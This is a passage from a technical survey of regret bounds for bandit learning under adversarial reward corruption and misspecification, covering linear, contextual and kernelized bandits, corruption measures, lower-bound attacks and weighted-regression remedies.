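To limit these weights, Liu and colleagues redraw any action whose length exceeds about √d. This requires sampling with continuous exponential weights, which makes long actions rare enough that redrawing them hardly changes the distribution. Their bonus, however, works only if the algorithm operates on (d+1)×(d+1) matrices instead of d-dimensional vectors. The penalty term in FTRL then rises from d/η to d²/η, where η is the learning rate, and balancing it against a stability term of ηdT gives √(d³T). Their bound is √(d³T) + d·C. The corruption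 term is optimal, but the other term is a factor of √d too large, and the algorithm probably does not run in polynomial time. A polynomial-time version has a bound of d³√T + d^{5/2}·C.

Qiwei Di and Quanquan Gu removed the extra √d in October 2026, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Their algorithm gives each action i a radius r_i ≥ 1 and divides the observation of a drawn action j by r_j. It then replaces G by Σ_l (p_l/r_l) x_l x_lᵀ, where x_l is the rescaled feature vector of action l, so that the estimates remain right on average. The radii are large enough that x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i ≤ r_i² for every action. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the weight of an observation of j in the estimate for i is at most

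√(x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i) · √(x_jᵀG⁻¹x_j) / r_j ≤ r_i.

After a further normalisation the bound is 3r_i, which does not depend on the action the learner drew. A rarely played action may still have a large radius, so the amplification does not vanish. But because the radii never shrink, the total harm to the estimate for i is at most 3C times the final radius of i, and a bonus proportional to that radius cancels it. The bonus adds about 3C times d log(dT) to the regret, which gives the term d·C.

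For K actions, the regret is √(dT log K) + d·C. Since this depends on K only through log K, a fine grid can replace a continuous action set, which gives d√T + d·C. But the grid may need about (1 + 2T)^d points. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is around 10⁴³, far more than any computer could store. Even for a small finite set, the algorithm has to solve a max-min problem in each round, and Di and Gu know of no efficient method that is guaranteed to solve it. They settled what regret is statistically possible, but whether a practical algorithm can achieve it remains open. According to their statement on AI use, the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy, and the two researchers checked the proofs.

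### When the learner does not know the budget

All these algorithms take the budget as an input. Without it, the two sums behave very differently.

Liu and colleagues apply a reduction by Wei and colleagues that turns an algorithm that needs to know C_∞ into one that does not, with an extra factor of log T in the regret. Jin and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to adversarial rewards. Both √d·C_∞ rates therefore still hold, up to logarithmic factors, when C_∞ is unknown.

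No such reduction can exist under C. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, with R no larger than T/16, then its regret is proportional to T on some two-armed problem with a corruption budget of C = 2R. Comparing two situations shows why. In both, arm 1 has mean 0.5.

Suppose arm 1 has mean 0.5 and the algorithm's regret is at most R when there is no corruption. If arm 2 has mean 0, each play of arm 2 adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner plays it at most 2R times. Now suppose arm 2 has mean 1, but the adversary subtracts 1 whenever the learner plays it. The learner sees the same feedback and again plays arm 2 at most 2R times, so the total corruption is at most 2R. Arm 2 is now the better arm, and the learner loses 0.5 in every round in which it plays arm 1. If T is a million and R is 1,000, a corruption budget of 2,000 is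 enough to cause a regret of about 499,000.

Against a randomised learner, a weak adversary would need a budget of C_∞ = T for the same attack.

This argument is also why bounds for unknown C include a C² term. An algorithm whose regret without corruption is about √T, the ideal rate, can suffer regret of order T once C reaches order √T, and T is then of order C². The simplest way to get such a bound is to run an algorithm for known C with √T as the guess for C. If C is at most √T, the regret is about d√T. If C is larger, the regret is at most T, which is less than C². The bound d√T + C² therefore always holds, but when C exceeds √T it is weaker than the trivial bound T.

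A larger guess makes the regret bound hold for larger values of C, but it also raises the bound, even if nobody attacks. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, a guess of 1,000 gives a bound of about 20,000 for any C up to 1,000. A guess of 10,000 gives a bound of 110,000 for any C up to 10,000, including C = 0. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, as He and colleagues showed.

Bogunovic and colleagues use a guess of the corruption that is large in the early, short epochs and shrinks in later ones. An adversary may then make their algorithm drop the best action late in the run. By then the epochs are long and corruption moves the estimates only slightly, so an action almost as good remains, and the extra regret is of order C².

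An experiment with 50 actions, 5 features, 40,000 rounds and C = 150 compared this version with the standard optimistic algorithm LinUCB and with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible parameter at random and plays the best action for it. All the algorithms ended with similar regret on average over ten runs. In the two worst runs, though, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still growing linearly at the end, while the robust algorithm's regret had levelled off. The averages don't show this because an attack on a standard algorithm tends either to fail or to succeed completely.

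### When the actions change from round to round

In linear contextual bandits, the rate in C is the same d√T + d·C, which the weighted-regression algorithm of He and colleagues achieves. The rate in C_∞ is not known. The best known upper bound is still d·C_∞, and the best known lower bound is √d·C_∞.

Liu and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, and it still appears to be open. In their October 2026 review of earlier work, Di and Gu mention no paper that closes the gap, and they suggest extending their own method to changing action sets.

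Randomized phased elimination does not carry over directly to changing action sets, because it needs the same actions to stay available for a whole epoch. The lower bound for deterministic learners still applies, since a fixed action set is a special case of a changing one. An algorithm that reaches √d·C_∞ would therefore have to randomize, which rules out the usual optimistic methods because they are deterministic.

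If the contexts vary enough by themselves, the problem becomes much easier. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner that always plays the action with the highest estimated reward and knows nothing about C. They assume that each feature vector includes a small random perturbation. Their bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

(1/λ₀)(√(dT) + C),

where λ₀ measures how much the features of the played actions vary in the direction in which they vary least. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d, and the corruption term is at least d·C. It is nevertheless linear in C although the learner does not know C. The two-arm attack fails here because the random perturbations make even a greedy learner collect data in every direction, and the adversary has to go on paying to falsify them.

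The amount of variation also mattered in their simulations. With 25 actions per round and C = 50, they attacked the learners by reversing the sign of θ in the feedback. After 5,000 rounds, regret was still rising linearly without perturbations but was nearly flat with perturbations of standard deviation 0.5. They also tested the learners on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, offering 30 random films out of 1,682 in each round and adding no perturbation. With C = 150 over 20,000 rounds, the greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks, though the researchers caution that a stronger attack might have succeeded.

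### Corruption that is linear in the features

Some papers restrict the adversary to corruptions of the form aᵀc_t, which amounts to replacing θ with θ + c_t in round t. The budget is then C_∞ = Σ_t max_a |aᵀc_t|. The restriction changes nothing in the ten-arm example, because a linear function can take any ten values on the ten unit vectors. It matters when there are more actions than features.

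The restriction to corruption of the form a_tᵀc_t also makes sense only if the adversary chooses c_t before seeing the action a_t. When the measure counts only the corruption on the action played, an adversary that sees a_t first can choose c_t to make a_tᵀc_t equal any number.

What the restriction buys is the factor √d. In the derivation at the start of this section, the average shift in the estimate for u becomes

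Σ_a p(a) uᵀG⁻¹a · aᵀc_t = uᵀG⁻¹Gc_t = uᵀc_t,

which is at most ε_t. The plan that reached 0.8√d·ε_t followed the sign of the weight, and that is not a linear function of the action.

The lower regret also follows from treating θ + c_t as the parameter vector in round t. The learner can then run an ordinary algorithm for adversarial linear bandits, just as it can run Exp3 when the arms are unrelated. Without knowing C_∞, it gets regret of about d√T on the altered rewards and at most about d√T + 2C_∞ on the true ones.

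Most work on linear corruption aims for something better than √T when corruption is small. Let Δ_min be the gap between the best action and the runner-up. Without corruption, a learner can achieve regret that grows only like log T, with a factor that depends on the gaps. "Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms guarantee this without knowing in advance whether the rewards are stochastic or adversarial. According to Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, existing algorithms of this kind have regret of order

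d log T/Δ_min + √(C_∞ · d log T/Δ_min)

under linear corruption. They count regret on the losses actually generated, corruption included, so a bound on true rewards may be larger by up to 2C_∞.

The factor 1/Δ_min can be larger than necessary, because playing a poor but informative action sometimes quickly reveals which of two close competitors is better. The quantity c* accounts for this. It is the least regret, per unit of log T, that a learner must incur to gather enough data to tell the best action from all others. Without corruption, c* log T is the best possible rate, and c* can be far smaller than 1/Δ_min. Zhao and Tan asked whether c* could also replace 1/Δ_min in the corruption term, which would then be about √(c*·C_∞).

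In November 2026 they proved that it cannot. They construct problems on one fixed, finite action set in which c* stays bounded while Δ_min is as small as one likes. If the budget and the horizon are large enough, every learner has regret of at least order

min{√T, √(C_∞/Δ_min)}

in some corrupted version of these problems. Roughly speaking, an adversary has to change rewards by only about Δ_min per round to hide which action is best, so its budget lasts for C_∞/Δ_min rounds. During that time the learner faces a fully adversarial problem, and the regret of such a problem grows with the square root of its length. Suppose Δ_min is 0.01, the budget is 2,500 and T is a million. The adversary can keep going for 250,000 rounds, and the lower bound is of order 500. If c* is about 1, the hoped-for √(c*·C_∞) would have been 50.

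Their algorithm comes close to this lower bound without needing the corruption budget as input. Its regret without corruption is of order c* log K log T, and its corruption term is √(C_∞ · d log K) / Δ_min^(129/256). The exponent of Δ_min in the lower bound is 128/256.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no smallest gap, since some actions can be arbitrarily close to the best one. Zhao and Tan give a two-dimensional example in which every learner has regret of at least order C_∞^{2/3} when the budget is about √T. No learner can therefore guarantee a corruption term that grows only like √C_∞, even for linear corruption.

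## Squared corruption, misspecification and weighted regression

Some regret bounds for linear bandits grow with the squares of the corruptions instead of their absolute values. They use one of two measures:

C_sq = √(T · Σ_t c_t(a_t)²) and C_sq,∞ = √(T · Σ_t max_a c_t(a)²).

C_sq, like C, measures corruption on the action played, while C_sq,∞, like C_∞, uses the largest corruption on any action in each round. The factor T makes the squared measures comparable with the plain sums C and C_∞. Wei and colleagues, who write C_sq,∞ as C^r, describe C_∞ as T times the arithmetic mean of the per-round corruptions and C_sq,∞ as T times their root mean square. The uniform misspecification, C_ms = T · max_{t,a} |c_t(a)|, is T times their maximum. Researchers usually state regret in terms of C_ms when the reward function is not quite linear. Wei and colleagues adopted C_sq,∞ partly because a regret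 bound in terms of C_sq,∞ also covers this case.

### How the measures compare

Liu and colleagues put all five measures in order:

C ≤ {C_∞, C_sq} ≤ C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms.

The inequality C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞ holds because the action played is one of the available actions, which is also why C ≤ C_∞. A mean never exceeds a root mean square (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_t |c_t| · 1 ≤ √(Σ_t c_t²) · √T), so C ≤ C_sq and C_∞ ≤ C_sq,∞. A root mean square never exceeds a maximum, so C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms.

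Either of C_∞ and C_sq can be larger than the other, as the ten-arm example with T = 10,000 shows. Besides cases A and B, we now consider a **case C**, in which the adversary corrupts every arm by an amount of 1 in each of 100 rounds and does nothing in the other 9,900.

| | C | C_∞ | C_sq | C_sq,∞ | C_ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (size 1 on arm 1, played in 100 rounds) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
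| Case B (size 0.01 on every arm, always) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Case C (size 1 on every arm, in 100 rounds) | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

C_sq is smaller than C_∞ in case A and larger in case C.

The gap between C_sq and C depends on how the corruption is spread over time. If N of the T rounds have corruption of size s and the rest have none, then C = Ns and C_sq = s√(NT), so C_sq/C = √(T/N). This ratio is 1 when every round is corrupted, 10 when 1% of the rounds are, and √T when only one is. The squared measures are therefore tight when corruption is spread evenly over the rounds and loose when it is concentrated in a few. When no corruption exceeds 1, squaring cannot increase it, so C_sq is at most √(CT), a limit that Case C reaches.

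C_sq also keeps growing after an attack ends. If the run in case C continues to a million rounds without further corruption, C stays at 100 but C_sq rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

Liu and colleagues attribute a regret bound of d√T + √d·C_sq to Foster et al. (2020) and Takemura et al. (2021), which holds even if the available actions change from round to round. The two papers state their bounds in C_sq,∞ and C_ms, but according to Liu and colleagues, small changes to the proofs give C_sq. Compared with the d·C term of the previous section, √d·C_sq multiplies a larger measure by a smaller factor. If all corruptions are the same size, √d·C_sq is smaller than d·C when √(T/N) < √d, that is, when the adversary corrupts more than a 1/d fraction of the rounds. In case B, √d·C_sq is 316 and d·C is 1,000. In case C, √d·C_sq is 3,160 and d·C is again 1,000.

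A bound of order √d·C_sq is consistent with the lower bound of order d·C. In the attack behind that lower bound, the adversary corrupts up to C of the first dC/2 rounds, or about two in every d. With T = dC/2, √d·C_sq is about 0.7·d·C. This is also why a deterministic algorithm can achieve √d·C_sq, as Liu and colleagues note, although none can achieve √d·C_∞.

### Where the square comes from

Ordinary least squares gives every observation the same weight in the fit. With V = λI + Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ, corruption moves the predicted reward of an action a by Σ_s (aᵀV⁻¹a_s) c_s, where c_s is short for c_s(a_s). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most

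√(Σ_s (aᵀV⁻¹a_s)²) · √(Σ_s c_s²) ≤ ‖a‖ · √(Σ_s c_s²),

where ‖a‖ is again the length of a in the metric V⁻¹. The last step holds because Σ_s (aᵀV⁻¹a_s)² = aᵀV⁻¹(Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ)V⁻¹a, and the matrix in the middle is no larger than V.

To keep the true θ in its confidence set, an optimistic learner therefore has to add √(Σ_s c_s²) to the radius. As in the analysis without corruption, the regret is of the order of the radius times Σ_t ‖a_t‖, and that sum is at most about √(dT). The regret due to corruption is then of order

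√(dT) · √(Σ_t c_t²) = √d · C_sq.

The factor √T in the definition of C_sq thus comes from summing the widths of the confidence set over T rounds.

Wei and colleagues use a slightly cruder version of the first step, replacing each aᵀV⁻¹a_s with ‖a‖‖a_s‖, as if all past actions pointed in the same direction as a. This adds a factor of √d, so their bound for linear contextual bandits is d√T + d·C_sq,∞.

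Earlier papers by Zhao, Zhou and Gu and by Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack bounded the length of each past action by a constant and added up the absolute corruptions instead of their squares, as He and colleagues explain. The radius then grows by about C and the regret by about C√(dT). In case C, √(Σ_t c_t²) is 10 and C is 100, so the corruption term is 3,160 with the square. With the plain sum it is 31,600, which is more than T.

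When the rewards themselves are adversarial, a square can also come from the exploration bonus. The bonus of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, offsets the bias from corruption once for the whole run, whereas an earlier bonus offsets it separately in every round. With the earlier bonus, the bias left over in round t is at most ε_t²/(4α), where ε_t is the largest corruption on any action in that round and α is the strength of the bonus. The bonus itself adds αd per round. The total over T rounds, Σ_t ε_t²/(4α) + αdT, is smallest when α is proportional to √(Σ_t ε_t²/(dT)), which makes it √d·C_sq,∞ instead of √d·C_∞.

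### An attack that costs √(CT)

Wei and colleagues use a noiseless example with one feature to show that a better proof cannot remove the squared corruption term for ordinary least squares.

The true parameter is θ = 1, so the reward of an action equals the action. The learner chooses between −1 and 1 in the first N rounds and between −ε and ε in later rounds, where ε is small. During the first N rounds, the adversary makes the rewards look as if θ were −1, so action 1 appears to earn −1 and action −1 appears to earn 1. Each of these rounds has corruption 2, so C = 2N.

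The estimate θ̂_t is Σ_s a_s y_s divided by a positive number. Each corrupted round adds −1 to the sum and each later, clean round adds ε², so the estimate stays negative until N/ε² clean rounds have passed. While it is negative, the learner plays −ε and loses 2ε per round.

Widening the confidence set does not change whether ε or −ε has the higher optimistic value. In one dimension the set is an interval [θ̂ − r, θ̂ + r], so the optimistic value of ε is ε(θ̂ + r) and that of −ε is ε(−θ̂ + r). If θ̂ is negative, −ε has the higher value for every r.

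The total regret is about 2N + 2ε · min{N/ε², T − N}. It is largest when ε = √(N/T). The estimate then stays negative until the end of the run, and the regret is about 2√(NT), which is of order √(CT). With T = 10,000 and N = 100, ε is 0.1, each corrupted round outweighs 100 clean ones, and the regret is about 2,180. C is 200, so a guarantee of the form √T + C would be 300. C_sq is 2,000, which is close to the actual regret.

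The weighting that causes this problem is correct for ordinary noise. An action of size 1 gives a signal ten times as strong as an action of size 0.1, so with equal noise its observation carries 100 times as much information. But an adversary can concentrate its corruption where the signal is strongest.

The example relies on action sets that change over time. With a fixed action set, phased elimination avoids the √(CT) term. For changing sets, Wei and colleagues found a method whose regret is linear in C_∞. It accepts a parameter θ′ as plausible only if, for every direction ξ, the sum Σ_s clip(a_sᵀξ)(a_sᵀθ′ − y_s) is small. Here clip limits its argument to between −ℓ and ℓ, and the condition must hold for about log T different values of ℓ. Corruption can change such a sum by at most ℓ·C_∞, however large the features are. The method is impractical, however, because checking every direction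 takes exponentially many constraints and the regret is d^{4.5}√T + d⁴·C_∞. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, the first term alone is about 3 million.

### Weighting observations by uncertainty

He and colleagues found a simple remedy in 2022. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, is the usual optimistic method with a weighted regression in which observations of unfamiliar actions have less influence. It gives the observation from round t the weight

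w_t = min{1, α/‖a_t‖},

where α is a threshold. The length ‖a_t‖ uses the inverse of the weighted matrix Σ_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} w_s a_s a_sᵀ, and the estimate is Σ_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} w_s a_s y_s. Familiar actions, with length below α, keep full weight.

The analysis has four steps.

1. Corruption adds at most Σ_s w_s ‖a_s‖ |c_s| to the radius of the confidence set. The choice of weights makes w_s‖a_s‖ at most α when the learner plays a_s, and the length of an action only shrinks as data accumulate. The corruption error is therefore at most αC.
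2. With noise of scale 1, the radius is about √d + αC, and the regret is of the order of this radius times Σ_t ‖a_t‖.
3. In rounds with full weight, the lengths add up to at most about √(dT), as before. In the other rounds w_t = α/‖a_t‖, so ‖a_t‖ = w_t‖a_t‖²/α. The weighted squares w_t‖a_t‖² add up to about d, so these lengths add up to about d/α.
4. The regret is therefore of order (√d + αC)(√(dT) + d/α). With α = √d/C, this is d√T + d·C, up to a constant factor.

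A smaller α limits the adversary's influence but slows learning about unfamiliar actions. At α = √d/C, the corruption error equals the error from noise. When C = 0, α is infinite, all weights are 1, and the algorithm reduces to the standard one. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least Δ_min, He and colleagues also prove a regret bound of d²/Δ_min + d·C, up to logarithmic factors.

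In the one-dimensional example, an action's influence on the ordinary least squares estimate is proportional to its square. Once the weights are below 1, the influence is proportional to the action's size, so a corrupted round outweighs about 10 clean rounds instead of 100. With C = 200, α = 0.005 and λ = 1, the estimate turns positive after about 830 clean rounds. The regret is then about 360, compared with 2,180 for the unweighted method. For general ε, the learner recovers within about N/ε clean rounds and incurs regret 2ε in each, so these rounds add regret of at most about 2N, which is of order C.

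### Weighting observations by noise variance

Other papers use weighted regression for a different purpose, to account for some observations being noisier than others. Statisticians do this by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its noise variance. Zhao and colleagues apply this to corrupted linear contextual bandits. Their learner sees an upper bound σ_t on the standard deviation of the noise along with each reward, and uses the weight 1/max{σ_t², (R+1)²/d}, where R bounds the size of the noise.

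When the learner knows C, their regret is of order

C·(d√(Σ_t σ_t²) + R√(dT)),

where C is the worst-action sum divided by R + 1. Without corruption, low noise helps considerably. With d = 10, T = 10,000, R = 1 and σ_t = 0.1, the expression in brackets is about 416, whereas d√T is 1,000. But the corruption level multiplies the whole expression. Case B has C = 50 in these units, so the bound is about 20,800, more than twice the number of rounds.

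If C is unknown, the factor is C². The algorithm then maintains about log T estimates and in each round updates one of them, choosing estimate ℓ with probability 2^{−ℓ}. Estimate ℓ therefore receives only about a 2^{−ℓ} share of the corruption, which is about one unit when 2^ℓ is near C. The learner combines each of these estimates with one based on all the data. Its regret is sublinear only when C is below T^{1/4}, which is 10 for T = 10,000. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack reported a better rate at about the same time, but Zhao and colleagues dispute the proof, arguing that it treats a conditional bound as unconditional.

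Variance weights do not protect against corruption, because an adversary can tamper with a precise observation as easily as with a noisy one, and the precise one has more weight. The one-dimensional example has no noise, so σ_t can be 0 in every round and all observations receive the same weight. The regression is then ordinary least squares with a rescaled penalty, and the √(CT) attack still works.

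Both methods apply the weights in the estimator, and the budget is still an unweighted sum. The proof of He and colleagues uses a weighted sum of corruptions, Σ_s w_s‖a_s‖|c_s|, but only as an intermediate step. This sum would be awkward as a budget because its weights depend on the learner's past choices.

### When the reward is not quite linear

The mathematics of adversarial corruption also applies when the learner's model is wrong. Suppose the expected click rate of an article a is f(a), and the best linear approximation aᵀθ is off by up to κ. To a learner that assumes linearity, this error looks like a corruption of c_t(a) = f(a) − aᵀθ in every round. The problem is called **uniform misspecification** and is naturally measured by C_ms = κT. The ten-arm example cannot be misspecified, because misspecification requires more actions than features.

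Corruption and misspecification differ in which reward counts as true. Under corruption, the true rewards are linear and the learner observes something else, whereas under misspecification the true reward is f and the learner observes it with only noise added. Defining regret with one reward instead of the other changes it by at most 2κT, which a bound in C_ms can absorb.

The best possible regret is d√T + √d·κT, up to logarithmic factors. The lower-bound proof of Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz relies on the fact that high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Take 3T actions of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most

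q = √(8 log(3T)/(d−1)).

One of them is chosen at random as the best action, and θ points in its direction with length κ/q. The linear model then gives the best action a reward of κ/q and every other action a reward of at most κ, so an error of κ can make all the other rewards exactly 0. The learner sees only zeros until it tries the best action. With 3T actions and T rounds, the probability that it never does is at least 2/3. In that case it loses κ/q in every round, which is about √d·κ up to a logarithmic factor.

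This regret grows in proportion to T because the errors never stop. If κ is 0.01 and d is 10, √d·κ is about 0.03 per round, however long the learner runs.

Under misspecification, using squared measures does not weaken the bound, since the errors can be equally large in every round. A bound of √d·C_sq gives the optimal √d·κT. With a budget of C = κT, the algorithm of He and colleagues guarantees only d·κT, which is larger by a factor of √d. They leave open whether their algorithm can achieve the best rates for misspecification and corruption simultaneously.

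If the learner knows a budget in both measures, the arguments above seem to be enough. Because all weights are at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz step for ordinary least squares also works for the weighted regression. The corruption error is then at most the smaller of αC and √(Σ_t c_t²). With α = √(d/T), the lengths add up to about √(dT) in both groups of rounds, and the regret is of order

d√T + min{d·C, √d·C_sq}.

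This does not help a learner that knows only C, since it cannot tell in advance how evenly the corruption will be spread.

### Errors that vanish near the best action

A uniform bound is often too pessimistic. People who build a model usually check it most carefully where it matters, for instance on articles that readers like, and care less about how it predicts the clicks on bad ones. Chong Liu, Ming Yin and Yu-Xiang Wang formalised this in 2023 as **gap-dependent misspecification**:

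|f(a) − aᵀθ| ≤ ρ·Δ(a), where Δ(a) = max_b f(b) − f(a).

The model has to be exact for the best action, and its error on any other action can be at most ρ times the gap between that action's expected reward and the best action's. With ρ = 0.1, if an article's click rate is 5 percentage points below the best, the model's estimate of that rate can be off by up to half a percentage point.

Under this condition a learner can avoid the term proportional to T. Liu and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that any algorithm with a good bound in chosen-action corruption will do. The corruption such an algorithm meets is

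C = Σ_t |f(a_t) − a_tᵀθ| ≤ ρ·Σ_t Δ(a_t) = ρ·Reg,

where Reg is the regret on the true rewards f. A learner that plays well thus meets little corruption. Suppose the algorithm guarantees a regret of A√T + B·C on the linear rewards. The linear model is exact for the best action, so switching to the true rewards adds at most ρ·Reg, and

Reg ≤ (A√T + Bρ·Reg)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is at most ½ and at most 1/(4B), the term with Reg on the right is at most half the left-hand side, so Reg is at most 4A√T. For linear bandits, A is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and B is of order d log T. Therefore, if ρ is at most of order 1/(d log T), the regret is of order d√T, up to the same logarithmic factors, as it would be if the model were exact.

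The algorithm needs its budget in advance, but here the budget depends on the algorithm's future regret. Liu and colleagues choose β so that the regret bound for an algorithm with budget β keeps the corruption below β. Suppose the corruption exceeded β at some point. Until just before the first such round, the budget was valid and the regret bound held, so the regret was too small to have brought the corruption up to β, a contradiction. The argument needs a guarantee that holds after every round, not only at the end. Allowing for random fluctuations, they obtain a regret of 6A√T plus smaller terms of order √T. The learner does not need to know ρ, as long as ρ is below the threshold.

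This argument requires the chosen-action measure. C_∞ would include the model's error on the worst available action in every round, even after the learner had stopped playing that action, so it would grow in proportion to T and make the bound useless. The same reduction works for linear MDPs, with ρ of order 1/(dH).

For linear bandits, Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that needs only the weaker condition ρ ≤ 1/(64√d). It eliminates actions in epochs, each about four times as long as the one before, and plays the actions in an approximately G-optimal design a set number of times. In each epoch, misspecification moves the estimated rewards by at most 2√d times the largest model error among the remaining actions. That error is at most ρ times their largest gap, so the estimates move by at most 1/32 of the gap. The algorithm can therefore halve the largest gap in every epoch,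 and the model error shrinks with it. The regret is again of order d√T.

The improvement from 1/d to 1/√d has the same source as the difference between √d·C_∞ and d·C. A model error is the same each time the learner plays an action, so it cannot be concentrated on the observations with the largest weight, as a strong adversary's corruption can. Only the average weight therefore matters. For the same reason, the learner does not have to randomise here.

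Chong Liu and his co-authors conjectured that a constant ρ, independent of d, would be enough. The construction with 3T nearly perpendicular actions disproves this. In that construction, every action except the best has a gap of κ/q and a model error of at most κ, so the ratio of error to gap is at most q. So for any ρ ≥ q, some problem forces every learner to incur regret proportional to T. Up to logarithmic factors, 1/√d is the largest ρ that any algorithm can tolerate.

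The constants leave a wide range of ρ undecided. With d = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the specialised algorithm has a guarantee for ρ up to about 0.0005, while the lower bound applies only from about 0.29. With d = 10, q is greater than 1 and the construction doesn't rule anything out.

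## Corruption in kernelized bandits

In a kernelized bandit, the learner estimates the reward at a point from samples at similar points, so a false sample also distorts the estimates around it. The estimate is the posterior mean, the kernel version of regularised least squares:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y_t.

Here y_t lists the observed rewards, K_t holds the similarities between the sampled points, and k_t(x) holds their similarities to x. Suppose the learner has a single sample, at x_1, and an adversary has added c to its reward. If k(x_1, x_1) = 1, the estimate at x moves by c·k(x, x_1)/(1 + λ). Take λ = 1 and the squared-exponential kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two points and ℓ is a length scale. The estimate moves by 0.5c at x_1, 0.30c at distance ℓ from x_1 and 0.07c at distance 2ℓ.

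If the adversary must choose its corruption before it knows which point the learner will sample, it chooses a function c_t(x) over the whole continuous domain in round t. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett measure corruption by the worst-action sum, C_∞ = Σ_t max_x |c_t(x)|, which adds up the largest absolute value of this function in each round. Their adversary knows f and the distribution from which the learner will draw its next point, but not which point will be drawn.

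The function c_t need not be smooth, even though f is. It can be a spike of height 1 at a single point, which adds 1 to C_∞. A learner that draws its point from a continuous density almost surely misses the spike. Against a deterministic learner, the adversary can put the spike at the next sampled point, and the corrupted observation then also distorts the kernel-based estimate of f at neighbouring points.

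*A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversary see x_t before choosing the corruption and counts only the corruption at the sampled point, C = Σ_t |c_t(x_t)|. As in linear bandits, C ≤ C_∞.

### How far corruption moves the estimate

Let w(x) = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x) be the weights of the samples in the estimate at x, and let c be the vector of corruptions on the sampled points. Corruption shifts the estimate at x by w(x)ᵀc. The 2020 bound on this shift follows in three steps.

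1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, |w(x)ᵀc| ≤ ‖w(x)‖₂ · ‖c‖₂, where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares.
2. The weights satisfy ‖w(x)‖₂ ≤ λ^{-1/2}σ_t(x), where σ_t(x) is the posterior standard deviation. To see this, write the kernel as an inner product of features, k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, and let M = λI + Σ_s φ(x_s)φ(x_s)ᵀ. Then w_s(x) = φ(x_s)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x) and σ_t²(x) = λφ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x), and the inequality follows as it did for ordinary least squares in linear bandits.
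3. The Euclidean norm of a vector is at most the sum of its absolute entries, so ‖c‖₂ ≤ C.

The estimate at x therefore moves by at most Cλ^{-1/2}σ_t(x). The learner adds Cλ^{-1/2} to β_t, the usual multiplier of the standard deviation, and otherwise runs GP-UCB. With λ = 1, its regret in round t is at most 2(β_t + C)σ_{t−1}(x_t). The standard deviations at the sampled points sum to at most 2√(γ_T T), so corruption adds at most 4C√(γ_T T) to the regret. The regret without corruption is about γ_T√T.

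A larger λ reduces the influence of each sample on the learner's estimates. This limits the damage from corruption but also slows learning. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett set λ = 1, mainly for mathematical convenience.

The paper defines its budget as C_∞, but these steps involve only the corruption at sampled points. The bound therefore also holds for C, against an adversary that sees x_t.

The third step is the wasteful one. If the learner knew a bound on ‖c‖₂, it could use that bound in place of C, and the corruption term would be ‖c‖₂√(γ_T T), up to a constant factor. This equals √γ_T · C_sq, the kernel counterpart of the √d · C_sq term in linear bandits. With T = 10,000 and γ_T = 10, and without constants, the two versions compare as follows:

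| Corruption on the sampled points | C | ‖c‖₂ | C√(γ_T T) | ‖c‖₂√(γ_T T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every round | 100 | 1 | 31,600 | 316 |
| 1 in each of 100 rounds | 100 | 10 | 31,600 | 3,160 |
| 1 in a single round | 1 | 1 | 316 | 316 |

The plain sum is exact when the adversary corrupts a single sample, but it is too large by a factor of √T when the adversary spreads the same total evenly over all T rounds.

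### Where the worst-action budget is needed

The widened algorithm incurs extra regret from its corruption budget even when there is no corruption. To avoid this, Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett run two copies of GP-UCB, each on its own data. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C_∞ and the fast copy otherwise, so the slow copy receives only about 1/C_∞ of the corruption. If c_t never exceeds B_0 in absolute value, the slow copy's total corruption is at most 3 + B_0 log(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ, so a constant widening of its confidence bounds is enough to protect it. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence bounds but avoids any point that the slow copy has ruled out. If the two sets of bounds contradict each other, the data have been corrupted, and the learner switches permanently to the widened algorithm.

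This argument requires C_∞, because an adversary that saw the sampled point could often tell which copy had chosen it and use its whole budget on the slow one.

When the budget is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm and picks copy i with probability 2^{−i}, much as Zhao and colleagues do with their estimates in linear bandits. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is (1 + C_∞)γ_T√T, so the budget multiplies the regret without corruption. The bound is at least linear in T, and therefore uninformative, once C_∞ reaches √T/γ_T, which is 100 when T = 1,000,000 and γ_T = 10.

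### Repeated plays

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues separated the two factors for a known C. Their algorithm, robust phased elimination, works in epochs whose planned length l doubles each time. In each epoch the learner

1. plans l samples, always at a remaining point with the greatest posterior standard deviation, which it can compute without seeing any rewards;
2. recomputes the standard deviations only when det(I + K/λ) has grown by a constant factor η since the last update, so that it plans many samples at the same point in between;
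3. plays every planned point as often as planned, and at least l·log η/(2γ_T) times;
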